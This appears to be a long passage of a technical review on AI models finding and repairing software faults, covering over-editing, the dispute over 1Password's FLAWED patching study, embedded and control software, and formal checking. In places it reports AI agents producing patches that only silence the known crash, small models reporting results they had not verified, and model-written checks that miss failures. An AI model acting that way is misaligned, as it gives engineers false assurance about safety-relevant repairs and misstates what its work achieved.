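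Goel and colleagues, by contrast, found that recent agents' patches to real projects contained about as little unnecessary code as the developers' own patches. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Goel and colleagues tested whole blocks of changed code. If an agent rewrites a whole function in one block, removing that block brings the fault back, so the whole block counts as necessary. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* instead compares the rewrite with a known one-line repair and counts most of the rewrite as unnecessary.

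Asking the model to preserve existing code reduces unnecessary changes. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested this on 400 short Python problems with planted faults. The instruction reduced the average amount of unnecessary change by about a third and the added complexity by 27%. The share of problems that the models solved at the first attempt also rose by 2.3 percentage points. Over-editing was still common, even in strong models such as GPT-5.5.

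For safety-relevant software, that instruction has almost no downside, but it shouldn't set a hard limit on the number of changed lines. A one-line limit would have excluded the motor controller's two-line reset and allowed the 42 A patch.

### The dispute over 1Password's FLAWED study

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published a much bleaker result in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*. It reported that only 26.0% of the patches in its tests were clean, meaning they removed the vulnerability without wrongly changing anything else. The press reported the figure widely, and people argued angrily about it.

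In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six serious vulnerabilities that had become public between March and May 2026, recently enough that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. One was "Copy Fail", which lets an ordinary user of a Linux system take full control of it. The others were in Chrome, Spring AI, ActiveMQ, Exim and Gemini CLI. In each case, the developers' fix had changed several files, functions or code paths.

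ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts per vulnerability, across nine prompts and three working arrangements that ranged from a single attempt to free exploration. Some prompts gave incorrect information about the cause or the fix, to imitate a developer who has misunderstood the problem. The researchers removed 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked up the real fix. The two models then graded the remaining 6,080 patches, and the researchers averaged their grades.

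| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Clean repair | 26.0% |
| Vulnerability removed, but other behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Vulnerability still there, a new one added, or both | 53.9% |

1Password reports a clean share of 31% when prompts included carefully checked guidance and 15% when the guidance was wrong. More than a third of the patches that graders accepted as removing the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, attackers could pass their own text to an unsafe component that executes expressions. Both models often disabled certain characters in the text, but the right fix was to replace the component with a restricted one. Disabling characters stops the known attack but may not stop one that uses different characters.

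#### Objections to how the study set up its tests

*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a critical analysis that the security firm Trail of Bits published in September. Some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. Excluding patches that seemed to rely on the real fix, Trail of Bits found that 86% (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the supplied exploit.

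These objections weaken the 26% as a measure of what the models can do. It is an average over conditions that the researchers chose, and a study with more wrong guidance would have reported a lower figure. A team that lets the agent run tests and doesn't mislead it should expect better results. People do give models wrong diagnoses by accident, as with the "sensor noise" diagnosis for the motor controller, so the condition was worth testing, but it needed its own headline figure.

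The 86% measures something different from the 26% and cannot replace it. It does not account for whether a variant of the exploit still works, whether the program still does its job, or whether the patch has introduced a new vulnerability. The 42 A patch would count as a success by this standard. Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits itself calls the figure far too generous as a measure of repair. The 86% also covers only about half as many patches as the 26%.

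Trail of Bits and 1Password both had an interest in the outcome. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) announces a joint project with OpenAI to find and fix bugs in open-source software, and Mierczuk and colleagues use two patches from that project as a case study. 1Password launched its new research unit with the paper. Neither interest shows who is right, but other researchers can examine the patches because 1Password released all 6,480.

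#### Objections to the grading

flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a blog post by Davi Ottenheimer, is mainly about how the study graded the patches. The models under test were also the graders, and their grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. The agreement figure is hard to interpret. The graders chose between five outcomes, so some of the mismatches may have been between two kinds of bad patch. The study also sent patches to human review when the two models disagreed, and if the 65.9% comes mostly from those, agreement on the rest was probably higher.

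Ottenheimer's more specific findings come from late sections of the paper. For Copy Fail, the graders were told to treat the Linux maintainers' fix as correct. That fix contained an off-by-one error, which the maintainers corrected in their next change. Of 783 patches, 248 reintroduced the error, and the graders noticed it in only 24 of those. In Chrome, around 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved the vulnerability elsewhere in the code, and the graders passed many of them as clean.

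Both mistakes make the models look better than they were, so correcting them would lower the clean share. Correcting for the misleading prompts would raise it. The critics agree that 26% is unreliable, but nobody has published a corrected figure.

Ottenheimer also points out that the study has no human baseline. The Linux maintainers got their first fix for Copy Fail wrong, and he writes that the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, also got one of their fixes wrong. Two cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that it would be unfair to compare models with a perfect developer.

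Ottenheimer reports a 65.0% success rate with correct guidance, while 1Password reports 31%. Both report about 15% with wrong guidance. The discrepancy is unexplained. The two sources may be counting different outcomes or using different versions of the paper, which 1Password updated on 26 October. Wrong guidance greatly lowers the success rate in both accounts, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

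#### Objections to the scholarship, and 1Password's reply

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises the standards of the FLAWED paper. The paper claims there is "very little prior work" on the subject but leaves out well-known studies such as Meta's AutoPatchBench. It contains arithmetic slips and a diagram that lacks the markings its caption describes. It also calls comments from three people in the industry "peer review". Hussain, who once worked at Trail of Bits, calls for a correction or retraction.

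These points are good reasons to read the paper carefully, but they don't change any patch's grade. Hussain doesn't offer a better estimate and reasonably argues that a critic doesn't need one to show that a claim is unsupported.

1Password later added a short response to its announcement, saying that the first phase modelled plausible constraints on developers, such as default settings, cost limits and mistaken information, and that these may have limited what the tools could produce. It said the next thing to study is stronger verification. 1Password thereby conceded a good part of Trail of Bits' case, but the announcement contains no reply to the criticism of the grading and still includes the 26.0% figure.

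### What survives the dispute

The 26% figure comes from about a thousand attempts at each of six difficult vulnerabilities, and the results varied a lot between the six, so it can't be treated as a general success rate for AI patches. More attempts at the same six would provide little evidence about how AI would do on a seventh.

Several findings don't depend on the disputed grades. The count of 248 comes from comparing each patch with the corrected Linux code, so anyone can repeat it with the released data. Even Ottenheimer accepts that the patches tend to close the demonstrated route of attack and miss a parallel one, and Shen and colleagues found the same tendency with entirely different methods. Every study that checked whether patches that stopped an attack also repaired the fault found some that did not.

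| Study | Known crash or exploit stopped | Repair also meets a stricter standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, best combinations | about 89% | about 71% | Review by hand |
| Le and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 61% | Developers' tests for the real fix |
| Shen and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 59% | Related crashes, outputs and unit tests |
| Mierczuk and colleagues, both models | 86% of 3,067 patches | 26% of 6,080 patches | Grades from two models |

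(The 89% is calculated from Team Atlanta's other figures, and its patches also had to pass the projects' existing tests.)

In the first three rows, between a fifth and two fifths of the patches that stopped the crash failed the stricter standard. That range is a better starting assumption than either 26% or 86%, although it comes from security bugs in ordinary software and from older models that newer ones have surpassed. Both studies that compared generations of models found clear improvement, so the share of wrong patches may well be lower now. How much lower is unknown, and a benchmark that only reruns the crash can't measure it.

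When attackers are already using a vulnerability, a patch that silences the crash but breaks part of a feature can be very useful if it blocks the known attack for a few days while the team works on a proper repair. Le and colleagues argue that such a patch is "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it gives false assurance, but that goes too far in this case. The damage comes from closing the report once the patch is in place.

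### Telling a repair from a workaround

A team without a reference patch can still tell the motor controller's two patches apart in several ways. The quickest is to check the program's state as well as its output. The counter should hold 1 after the first 41 A sample in the field log, because that sample is high, but with the limit at 42 A it holds 0. The team can therefore detect the faulty patch using the same log that it passes, without designing a new test.

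The team can also run the old and patched programs on inputs that the old one handled correctly and look for differences. For example, the 42 A patch changes what happens at a sustained 41 A, which neither the bug report nor the requirement calls for. Shen and colleagues suggest this comparison for real projects but acknowledge that a correct patch sometimes has to change behaviour too. An engineer then has to use the requirement to explain each difference. In PatchBench, the agents' average score would have been 8.1 percentage points higher without the check on outputs. The researchers examined the 18 Codex patches that only this check had rejected and found that all 18 were wrong.

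Having more than one patch to compare also helps. Team Atlanta had a model choose between patches that several agents had produced for the same crash, without telling it which were correct. In nearly every setting, the chosen patches were correct more often than those of the best single agent, and three candidates were enough. Comparing a patch that adds a reset with one that changes a limit raises the question of why the second changes the limit at all. However, the choice is still a model's judgment, and if every candidate is wrong, the model will choose a wrong one.

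A team buying a repair tool has to judge other people's measurements. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) recommends asking the vendor whether the score covers the maintainers' tests or only the crash, whether the agent had internet access or the project's history, what the prompt told it about building and testing, and how the vendor counted timeouts and errors in the test setup. Errors in the test setup can make a tool's score too low. In one of Le and colleagues' runs, an agent repaired a web framework correctly, but the automatic scoring recorded a failure because a test the agent had added clashed with the developers' test file.

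## Debugging embedded code and control models

Most measurements so far come from programs that run on an ordinary computer, where a model can often read everything relevant and rerun a test in seconds. Under those conditions, recent models identified the faulty line in short Python programs up to 99.9% of the time. Models rarely have those conditions when debugging software for a truck, a train or a pacemaker. Current models still do well on small firmware tasks when they can operate simulated hardware, but they do much worse when the evidence lies outside the code they can see.

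### What the source code leaves out

Suppose the team has repaired the motor controller by adding the reset, and the product also has a button that clears the counter. Pressing the button triggers an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause the running code and run another function. To carry out `over_count = over_count + 1`, the processor reads the counter, adds one and writes the result back. If the button's function clears the counter between the read and the write, the processor overwrites the zero with the old value plus one, and the motor may stop too early. Each line looks correct on its own, and replaying the field log would almost never trigger the interrupt between the read and the write.

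Some of an embedded program's state is in the hardware. A current sensor, for example, may have a register (a small memory cell inside the chip) that sets its measuring range. If the startup code writes the wrong value to that register, the program could read a 41 A current as 20.5 A. The source code shows only a number being written to an address, and the chip's datasheet explains what the number means.

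Many control engineers draw their controllers instead of writing the code by hand. They use connected blocks in Simulink and charts of states and transitions in its companion, Stateflow. A generator can then produce C code from the drawing. An AI model should repair the drawing rather than the generated C, because otherwise the fault returns the next time someone generates the code.

Requirements are often in separate documents too. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, give an example from PX4, an open-source drone autopilot. The specification of its command protocol says that one parameter sets how the drone leaves a holding pattern, but PX4 also reads the parameter as a heading. Nobody could recognise this as a fault from the PX4 code alone.

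Much of this code is proprietary, so it is unlikely to be in a model's training data, and the company that owns it may not allow engineers to send it to a hosted service.

### Older results on C and C++

Most embedded software is written in C or C++, and models may be worse at those languages. *Defects4C* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) collected 248 bugs and 102 vulnerabilities from real C and C++ projects, each with a fix confined to one function and at least one test that exposes the fault. Even when models could see the error messages and try again, the best result among the 24 tested was 27 repaired bugs (10.9%) and 7 repaired vulnerabilities (6.9%). These patches passed the tests, but some may still be wrong.

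The programming language probably wasn't the main problem, since GPT-4 repaired 93% of the faults in a collection of C programs from programming contests in a single attempt, compared with 9% of those in Defects4C. Contest programs are short and self-contained, and the models may have seen them in training. Wang and colleagues found that about half of the vulnerabilities one model failed to repair needed a long patch or changes in several places, and 28% needed information from outside the function, such as a data structure or a global variable.

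The percentages are out of date because they come from models of the GPT-4 generation. GPT-4 was also given only two attempts per fault in the repeated setting because of its cost. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved 59% of the tasks in PatchBench, where the security faults are located away from the crash. PatchBench is a different test, so this result can't show how much better a current model would do on Defects4C, and nobody appears to have published a rerun. Current models probably still need context from elsewhere in the program, though a coding agent can now open the other files itself.

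### Firmware with simulated hardware

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much access to hardware helps in *EmbedGym*. They emulated four small processors and 41 attached components, such as sensors, displays and motors, and gave eight models 598 tasks. An agent had to write firmware from a description and a wiring table. Hidden tests then changed the inputs at set times and checked how the hardware responded.

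| What the agent could do | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Compile the program | 79.9% |
| Also run it and read its text output | 80.8% |
| Also change the inputs and inspect the hardware's state | 89.1% |

When the agent had only a compiler, 99.7% of its programs compiled, so compiling was almost no evidence that a program worked. Text output fixed 7.1% of the tasks but broke another 6.1%, so it barely helped. One program was supposed to switch a sensor between measuring ultraviolet and ambient light, but it set the wrong control bit and never measured ultraviolet. It printed zero, as a working sensor would indoors. The agent noticed the fault only after it set the simulated ultraviolet light to 1,500 and the reading stayed at zero.

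The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2% of the tasks with full access, compared with about 93% when it could only compile the code. With only a compiler, the models scored 12.3 percentage points lower on Zephyr, a less familiar operating system for small devices, than on the popular Arduino framework.

Agents with access to the hardware did not always use it well. In 43% of the remaining failures, the agent overlooked a bug that was visible in its own simulation output. In another 35%, the agent tried only normal inputs. An engineer can reduce the second problem by including in the request a list of abnormal inputs, such as a disconnected sensor or a reading exactly at the limit.

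The simulation closely matched real hardware. Zhao and colleagues loaded 60 of the programs, half of which had passed in simulation, onto real boards, and 59 behaved the same way. The exception was a compass program that never read one of the three axes. According to the datasheet, the chip should then stop updating, as it did in simulation. The real board had a cheap copy of the chip that kept updating, so the faulty program appeared to work, and a bench test with that board would have missed a fault that the genuine chip exposes.

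These agents were debugging code they had just written from a clear description. That is easier than finding an old fault in somebody else's product, so the 98.2% is not an estimate of how well they would find such faults.

Two smaller studies had similar results. In *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026), access to real radio equipment raised the share of wireless tasks that agents completed from 54% to 79%, but small models often reported results they had not verified. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) used five simulated controllers, including a pressure vessel that must open its vent when the door opens or a sensor reading becomes too old. When the models could use their own tests but got no feedback from the hidden ones, gpt-5.4 passed in 14 of 15 runs and qwen3.5-27B, an open model that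 fits on a single graphics card, passed in 9. A company that can't send its code outside can use the open model to generate hypotheses, though it is clearly weaker.

### Diagnosing failures from vehicle recordings

When a driverless mining truck stops for no obvious reason, engineers have a short ticket and several gigabytes of recorded signals, and they often can't reproduce the event. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 12 past incidents of this kind at Volvo Autonomous Solutions in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*. The task is close to one that a safety team would give a model.

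One study compared a single agent with a group of agents that each followed a different method, such as building a fault tree or tracing calls through the code. Both had the same tools and returned three ranked hypotheses.

| Among the top three hypotheses | Group of agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right module | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Right file | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Right function | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
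| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

Seegers and colleagues acknowledge that a difference of two incidents could easily be chance. Two Volvo engineers who knew the real fixes also graded the group's hypotheses. One accepted a hypothesis in nine incidents and the other in four. In three incidents, the agents named a correct file or module, but neither engineer accepted their explanation of the failure.

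The person who files a ticket often suggests a cause, and this can mislead a model. One truck had stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The software searched for impassable ground only below a certain speed, so when the truck briefly exceeded its speed limit, the search switched off and the software missed the drop. The reporter had noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed the reporter's theory. In the group, only one agent saw that theory. The others received a neutral description that kept the observation about speed, and one of them found the cause.

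Deleting the reporter's theory altogether would have been a mistake, because in another incident the agent assigned to examine that theory was the only one to find the correct explanation. Both engineers gave that explanation the top grade. A team can easily do the same by asking the model once with the reporter's theory and once with only the observations.

An earlier study of train software shows how convincing a wrong diagnosis can be. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in Train Control Software*, Hermawan, Bucaioni and colleagues gave seven models 15 logs of failed tests from Alstom, which runs its software against a simulated train. The models had to choose one of five causes for each failure: a wrong test setup, a signal that timed out, an outdated bug fix, an aborted test, or unknown. Alstom's experts had established the right answers by hand.

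Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental did best, with 10 of 15 correct (66.7%). The average across the seven models was 32.4%, and o3-mini got one right, fewer than the three expected from random guessing among five causes. Yet the researchers gave o3-mini's reasoning 3.93 out of 5, the second-highest score. In one case, the last log entry showed the test waiting for a signal, and a model diagnosed a signal timeout in 11 orderly steps. But the log also listed the test's total duration as zero, a sign that the test had been aborted.

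These models date from around early 2025 and are now history as well. With 15 logs, even the best score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 85%. The models also saw only the log, without the test script, the signal values or the code, and they chose from broad categories instead of locating a fault. (*Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026) works with recordings from car software tests, but its models identify a faulty sensor signal, which is again a different question from where the code is wrong.)

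### Finding flaws in drone autopilots

The drone study by Liang and colleagues is about finding unknown flaws rather than repairing reported ones, but it shows how strongly the result depends on what the model can read. In one PX4 flaw, an operator changes the drone's home altitude during flight. The program then uses the new altitude to check whether the drone has reached its next waypoint, but the motors still steer towards the old altitude. As a result, the drone never registers its arrival and circles indefinitely.

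GPT-5.4 found this flaw in all three attempts when it received only the relevant pieces of code. When given the complete source files for navigation and missions, it and three other models missed the flaw every time and reported simpler problems, such as numeric overflow. The researchers already knew the flaw when they selected the pieces by hand, so their selection revealed much of the answer. The result still suggests that an engineer who can trace one command through the program should give the model that trace before the full files.

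Liang and colleagues then automated the selection and searched PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot. Their agents suspected 428 flaws but set aside 235 because confirming them required particular hardware, such as a camera mount or a winch. After testing the rest in simulation, the system reported 147, of which two experts rejected 40 as false alarms. Removing duplicates left 105 real flaws. That is a very useful result, but more than half of the suspected flaws were never tested and should count as open questions, not as false alarms.

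### Repairing Simulink-Stateflow models

Irshad, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *Hype Meets Reality*, tested language models on the graphical side of control software. They started from FlowRepair, an existing tool that repairs Stateflow charts by trial and error:

1. It runs the tests and ranks states and transitions by how strongly they are associated with the failing ones.
2. It picks a suspicious state or transition and makes a small random change, such as replacing `>` with `>=`.
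3. It simulates the changed controller together with the physical system.
4. If the failure has become shorter, milder or later, and no worse in the other respects, it keeps the change and tries more changes in the same place.

FlowRepair makes 15 kinds of random change to a chart. Irshad and colleagues replaced ten of them with a language model, which rewrote the label of the chosen state or transition. They kept the other five, which alter the chart's structure, for example by redirecting a transition. They ran both versions five times on each of 19 faulty charts, with one hour per run. The charts came from a pacemaker, a fridge, a door and an elevator. An engineer compared the plausible patches with the developers' repairs.

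| Source of the label changes | Charts with a plausible patch | Charts with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| FlowRepair's random changes | 18 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5 | 4 |

The random changes performed far better than the language models. No language model repaired an elevator fault that needed only `*` changed to `+`. Of the four charts that each model repaired, one is weak evidence of debugging ability because the prompt included that exact repair as an example.

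The pacemaker faults went the other way. In one, a state set an output to the fixed value 125 where it should have calculated `VENT_Sensitivity/5*100`. FlowRepair never repaired it, while GPT-5.5 produced 14 correct patches per run on average. A tool that makes one small random change at a time is unlikely to hit on that formula, but a model can guess it from the variable names. (The faults had been public for some time, so GPT-5.5 could also have remembered it.)

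In this comparison, the prompt contained only one label and a list of variables, without the rest of the chart or the simulation results from the model's previous attempt. FlowRepair's settings had been tuned on these same charts, and the hour included the time spent waiting for the model. The study is good evidence against using a language model as a drop-in replacement for random edits. It doesn't show how well an agent would do if it could read the whole chart and run the simulation, which is how engineers would more likely use one. Irshad and colleagues suggest feeding the simulation results back to the model.

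### A trial on one's own past faults

None of these studies tested AI models on a certified aircraft's software or an industrial controller, and two pacemaker charts provide little evidence about medical devices in general. Even another truck manufacturer can't assume that Volvo's results apply to its own code. A team with a record of solved faults can run a more relevant test by trying a model on those faults.

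1. **Choose the faults by a rule.** Taking every serious fault from the last two years avoids favouring the memorable ones. (Seegers and colleagues chose their 12 incidents for variety, which is a good way to learn what a model misses but a poor way to estimate how often.) The set should include some reports whose cause was outside the code, such as a loose connector, so that blaming the code is sometimes wrong.
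2. **Hide the answers.** For each fault, the model gets the code as it stood just before the fix. The team removes all later version history, any comments written after the diagnosis, and the test that came with the fix, and it blocks internet access. For open-source components, faults fixed after the model's training ended are safest.
3. **Supply what the engineer had at the time.** This means the original ticket, including any wrong theory, along with the recordings, datasheets and requirements.
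4. **Tune the prompt on other faults.** Faults that the team used to improve the instructions don't count towards the result.
5. **Fix the grading rule first.** A diagnosis might count as right only if an engineer following it would change the right thing for the right reason. Two people who know the fix should grade separately, since Volvo's two engineers disagreed about whether the agents had solved 5 of the 12 incidents.

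Suppose the model gets 30 of 30 diagnoses right. By the 3/n rule for trials without a miss, the 95% upper bound on its error rate, *p*, is about 10%. The exact value is slightly lower:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

So a model that is wrong on nearly one fault in ten would still get a perfect score in one trial out of 20. The table gives the same bound for other results.

| Faults in the trial | No wrong diagnoses | One wrong | Two wrong |
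|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% | 10% |

Repeated runs on the same fault don't count as extra trials. For gpt-5.4's 14 passes in 15 runs, García-Carrasco and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 99%, but the runs cover only five tasks, so the uncertainty about a sixth task is larger than that. A small trial can rule out a bad model but not choose between two good ones. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that with 15 runs per model, if one model passes half the time, another would have to pass about 44 percentage points more often for the test to detect the difference reliably.

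An error rate of up to 10% is good enough for hypotheses that an engineer will test anyway, but far too high for a verdict that replaces a check. What the model got wrong also matters more than how often it was wrong. Suppose its only mistake was to blame a noisy sensor for a fault in a braking function, and its explanation would have persuaded the team to close the report. The team would then know to check that kind of answer first.

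## Checking the repair with tools that do not rely on the model

A trial on past faults gives a team an error rate for the model, but the team still has to decide whether to accept each new patch. Conventional tools can help because their results don't depend on a language model. However, a check is less independent if the repair model decided what counts as correct. For example, a test written by the model may check for the same wrong behaviour that its patch produces.

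The table applies five kinds of check to the motor controller patch that raises the limit to 42 A.

| Check | What it can establish | Result for the 42 A patch |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests written from the requirement | The program behaves correctly on the inputs tried | A sustained 41 A test fails |
| Mutation testing | Whether the tests would detect small faults | Reveals that the two existing tests leave the limit open |
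| Static analysis | Whether certain kinds of mistake exist on any path through the code | Nothing to report, since 42 is as legal a number as 40 |
| Model checking | Whether a property holds for every input sequence | Returns the counterexample 41, 41, 41 |
| Proof | That a property follows from the code and stated assumptions | No valid proof exists |

Static analysis does not flag this patch, but it could catch a fault that the tests miss. For example, if the button's interrupt function and the main code both write to the counter without protection, an analyser can report the conflict even if no test triggers it.

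### Testing the tests

Mutation testing makes small, deliberate changes to a program and reruns the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. If all the tests pass on a mutant, they would also miss a real fault of that kind. Here are four mutants of the correctly repaired controller, run against the two original tests.

| Change to the repaired program | Field log test | Sustained 60 A test | Detected? |
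|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reset | fails | passes | yes |
| Shut off at 4 instead of 3 | passes | fails | yes |
| Raise the limit from 40 to 42 | passes | passes | no |
| Replace `>` with `>=` in the comparison with 40 | passes | passes | no |

The third mutant has the same limit as the wrong patch, so a team that had done this exercise before asking for a repair would have known that its tests could not rule out such a patch. A test with a sustained current of 41 A detects the third mutant, and a test that requires the motor to keep running at a steady 40 A detects the fourth.

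Some mutants can't be detected because they behave exactly like the original. For example, replacing `over_count >= 3` with `over_count == 3` changes nothing if the motor stays off once the counter reaches 3. Somebody therefore has to look at the undetected mutants.

Good test suites miss many faults too. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) mutated recently changed functions in three well-known Python libraries. The existing tests detected 59% of the mutants in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in pandas. The researchers had picked changes that the tests did not fully cover, so the figures for the whole libraries would probably be higher.

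### The requirement as a property

A model checker needs the requirement in a form that a machine can evaluate. Let *h* be the number of consecutive samples above 40 A, ending with the latest one. The property "three consecutive samples above 40 A cause a trip" then becomes:

h = 3 ⇒ the motor is off

The model checker explores every state that the program can reach, keeping track of *h* alongside the program's own counter. For the 42 A patch, it soon finds this path:

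| Sample (A) | h | Program's counter | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | running |
| 41 | 1 | 0 | running |
| 41 | 2 | 0 | running |
| 41 | 3 | 0 | running, which violates the property |

The sequence 41, 41, 41 is a counterexample, and an engineer can replay it on the real program in seconds. Any three readings above 40 A and up to 42 A would also work, so a tool might return different numbers.

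The same search finds no error in the patch that adds a reset. A sample above 40 A raises both *h* and the counter by one, and any other sample sets both to zero. The two numbers are therefore always equal, and the only reachable pairs are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The motor shuts off at (3, 3). Checking these four states covers every sequence of samples, however long. The argument that the two numbers stay equal is also the main part of a proof that the patch is correct. When a program has too many states to enumerate, an engineer or a model has to find such an argument, and a proof checker then verifies each step.

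But the original faulty program satisfies this property as well. Its counter never falls, so it is always at least as high as *h*, and the motor always stops in time. The field complaint was that it stopped too early, which needs a second property:

the motor shuts off ⇒ h = 3

The original program violates this property with the samples 41, 39, 41, 41, because the counter reaches 3 when *h* is only 2. A team that specified only the first property would have formally verified a controller that still had the reported fault.

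*DafnyCert* (2026) describes a way to catch this kind of gap. It defines a specification as weak if two programs can both satisfy it and still behave differently on some permitted input. To find such a pair, the tool mutates the program, keeps the mutants that still pass verification, and runs them to look for a difference. If the specification includes only the first property, deleting the reset from the repaired controller produces a mutant that still passes verification but behaves differently on the inputs in the field log. No such pair exists once the second property is added.

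### A failing assertion as a clue for the model

A violated property can also help the model find the fault. In October 2026, Das, Jha and colleagues tested this on the hardware design of BRISC-V, an open-source processor (*Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs*). They planted 59 faults, one at a time, in six modules of 171 to 381 lines. Each module came with assertions, which are properties that the hardware must satisfy at all times.

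GPT-5.5 first received only the faulty code. If its patch left any assertion failing, it tried again with the failing assertions in the prompt. The model checker JasperGold evaluated each patch in about a second or less.

In one case, the researchers had changed `if (hit)` to `if (!hit)` in the part of the processor that keeps the cores' cached data consistent. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 missed this change and suggested a possible endless loop elsewhere. After being shown a failing assertion that specified what must happen when `hit` is true, it identified and corrected the inverted condition.

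The model repaired 28 of the faults from the code alone and another 30 with the assertions, leaving one unrepaired. The assertions mattered most where nothing in the code indicated the intended behaviour. The model needed them for all 12 faults that altered a constant or attached an `else` to the wrong `if`, but it repaired all six faults in the clock settings without help. When the researchers planted eight faults at once in each of two modules, the model repaired 15 of the 16.

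Some of the 30 repairs might have happened without the assertions, because the second prompt also stated that the first answer was wrong. The study had no comparison group that got a second attempt without the assertions. "Repaired" means only that the assertions passed, and they covered between 89% and 98% of each module by the tool's own measure. Every planted fault violated at least one assertion, so the study could not include a fault in the uncovered part.

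Writing good assertions was the hard part. Das and colleagues took two published tools that use language models to generate assertions and tried them on another chip design. Most of the resulting assertions passed or failed without any pattern.

### Locating a fault with a verifier or a model

A verifier's output can also locate a fault without a language model. Dafny is a programming language in which the specification is part of the source code, and its verifier tries to prove that the two agree. When the proof fails, it can return a counterexample with the lines that lead to the failure. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization*, built a tool that collects several of these:

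1. It records the path that the first counterexample takes through the code.
2. It blocks that path and runs the verifier again, which may then find a different way to fail.
3. It repeats this until no new failure appears.
4. It ranks the lines, putting those that occur on the most failing paths first and breaking ties in favour of deeply nested code.

The study compared how often the tool and the open-weight model qwen3-coder-next named the faulty line in 500 Dafny programs, each with one planted fault.

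| Method | First | Within the first five | Anywhere in its list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier-based tool | 43% | 78% | 84% |
| Model, source code only | 58% | 68% | 73% |
| Model, with the verifier's error message | 37% | 50% | 51% |
| Model, with the error message and the tool's ranking | 46% | 76% | 77% |

The model was better at picking a single line, but the tool more often produced a list that contained the fault. This second difference is partly because the model was prompted to prefer short lists. Silva and colleagues deliberately did not optimise the model, and it could not run the verifier itself, so a current coding agent would probably do better. The tool has the advantage of giving the same ranking every time and basing it on an actual failing path.

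The verifier's error message made the model much worse at finding the fault, although a failing assertion had helped GPT-5.5. This is probably because the assertions described what the hardware was supposed to do, which GPT-5.5 had not been given before. The model working on Dafny code already had the specification, and the error message mainly pointed to the condition that had failed. The model then often identified the line with that condition as the cause, which it can't be. A team should therefore give the model the violated requirement and the counterexample as well as the name of the failed check.

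### Why checks by the same model are weaker evidence

Developers may want the model that wrote a patch to write the checks as well. Cao, Deng and Kersting studied a related arrangement in *Blind to What They Can Fix* in November 2026. Agents wrote programs for two arcade games, a survival game, a simulated web service and a set of simulated everyday apps, and improved them until the programs scored well. The agents also wrote runtime checks meant to raise an alarm if something the program relied on stopped being true. The researchers then changed the environment and looked at the cases where a program lost more than half of its performance.

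The results below are for Codex running on GPT-6.1 Sol. The last column gives the results for a simple rule outside the program that raises an alarm when the number of successes falls below half its usual level.

| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% |
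| Web service | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 28 | 89% | not applicable |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% |

In the game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. The researchers then changed the game so that divers swam away, and the submarine never reached one again. The check covered a step the agent had thought of, but not the rescues themselves, so it had nothing to evaluate and raised no alarm when rescues fell to zero.

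The agents could have fixed most of these failures. When the researchers called Codex back without saying what had changed, it repaired at least 90% of the failures that had raised no alarm in the three tasks where they measured this. A model's ability to repair failures therefore does not guarantee that its checks will detect them.

When Codex was told that only a broken check would call it back, it wrote new Seaquest programs whose checks missed 6% of failures instead of 69%. In AppWorld, the figure fell from 95% to 0%. Three open-weight models still missed 84% to 100%. The study concerns programs whose surroundings change, not patches under review, and some of its samples are small. But a check much like the diver check could be written for the motor controller. A model that wrote the 42 A patch might check that the counter rises after every sample above 42 A, and that check would always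 pass.

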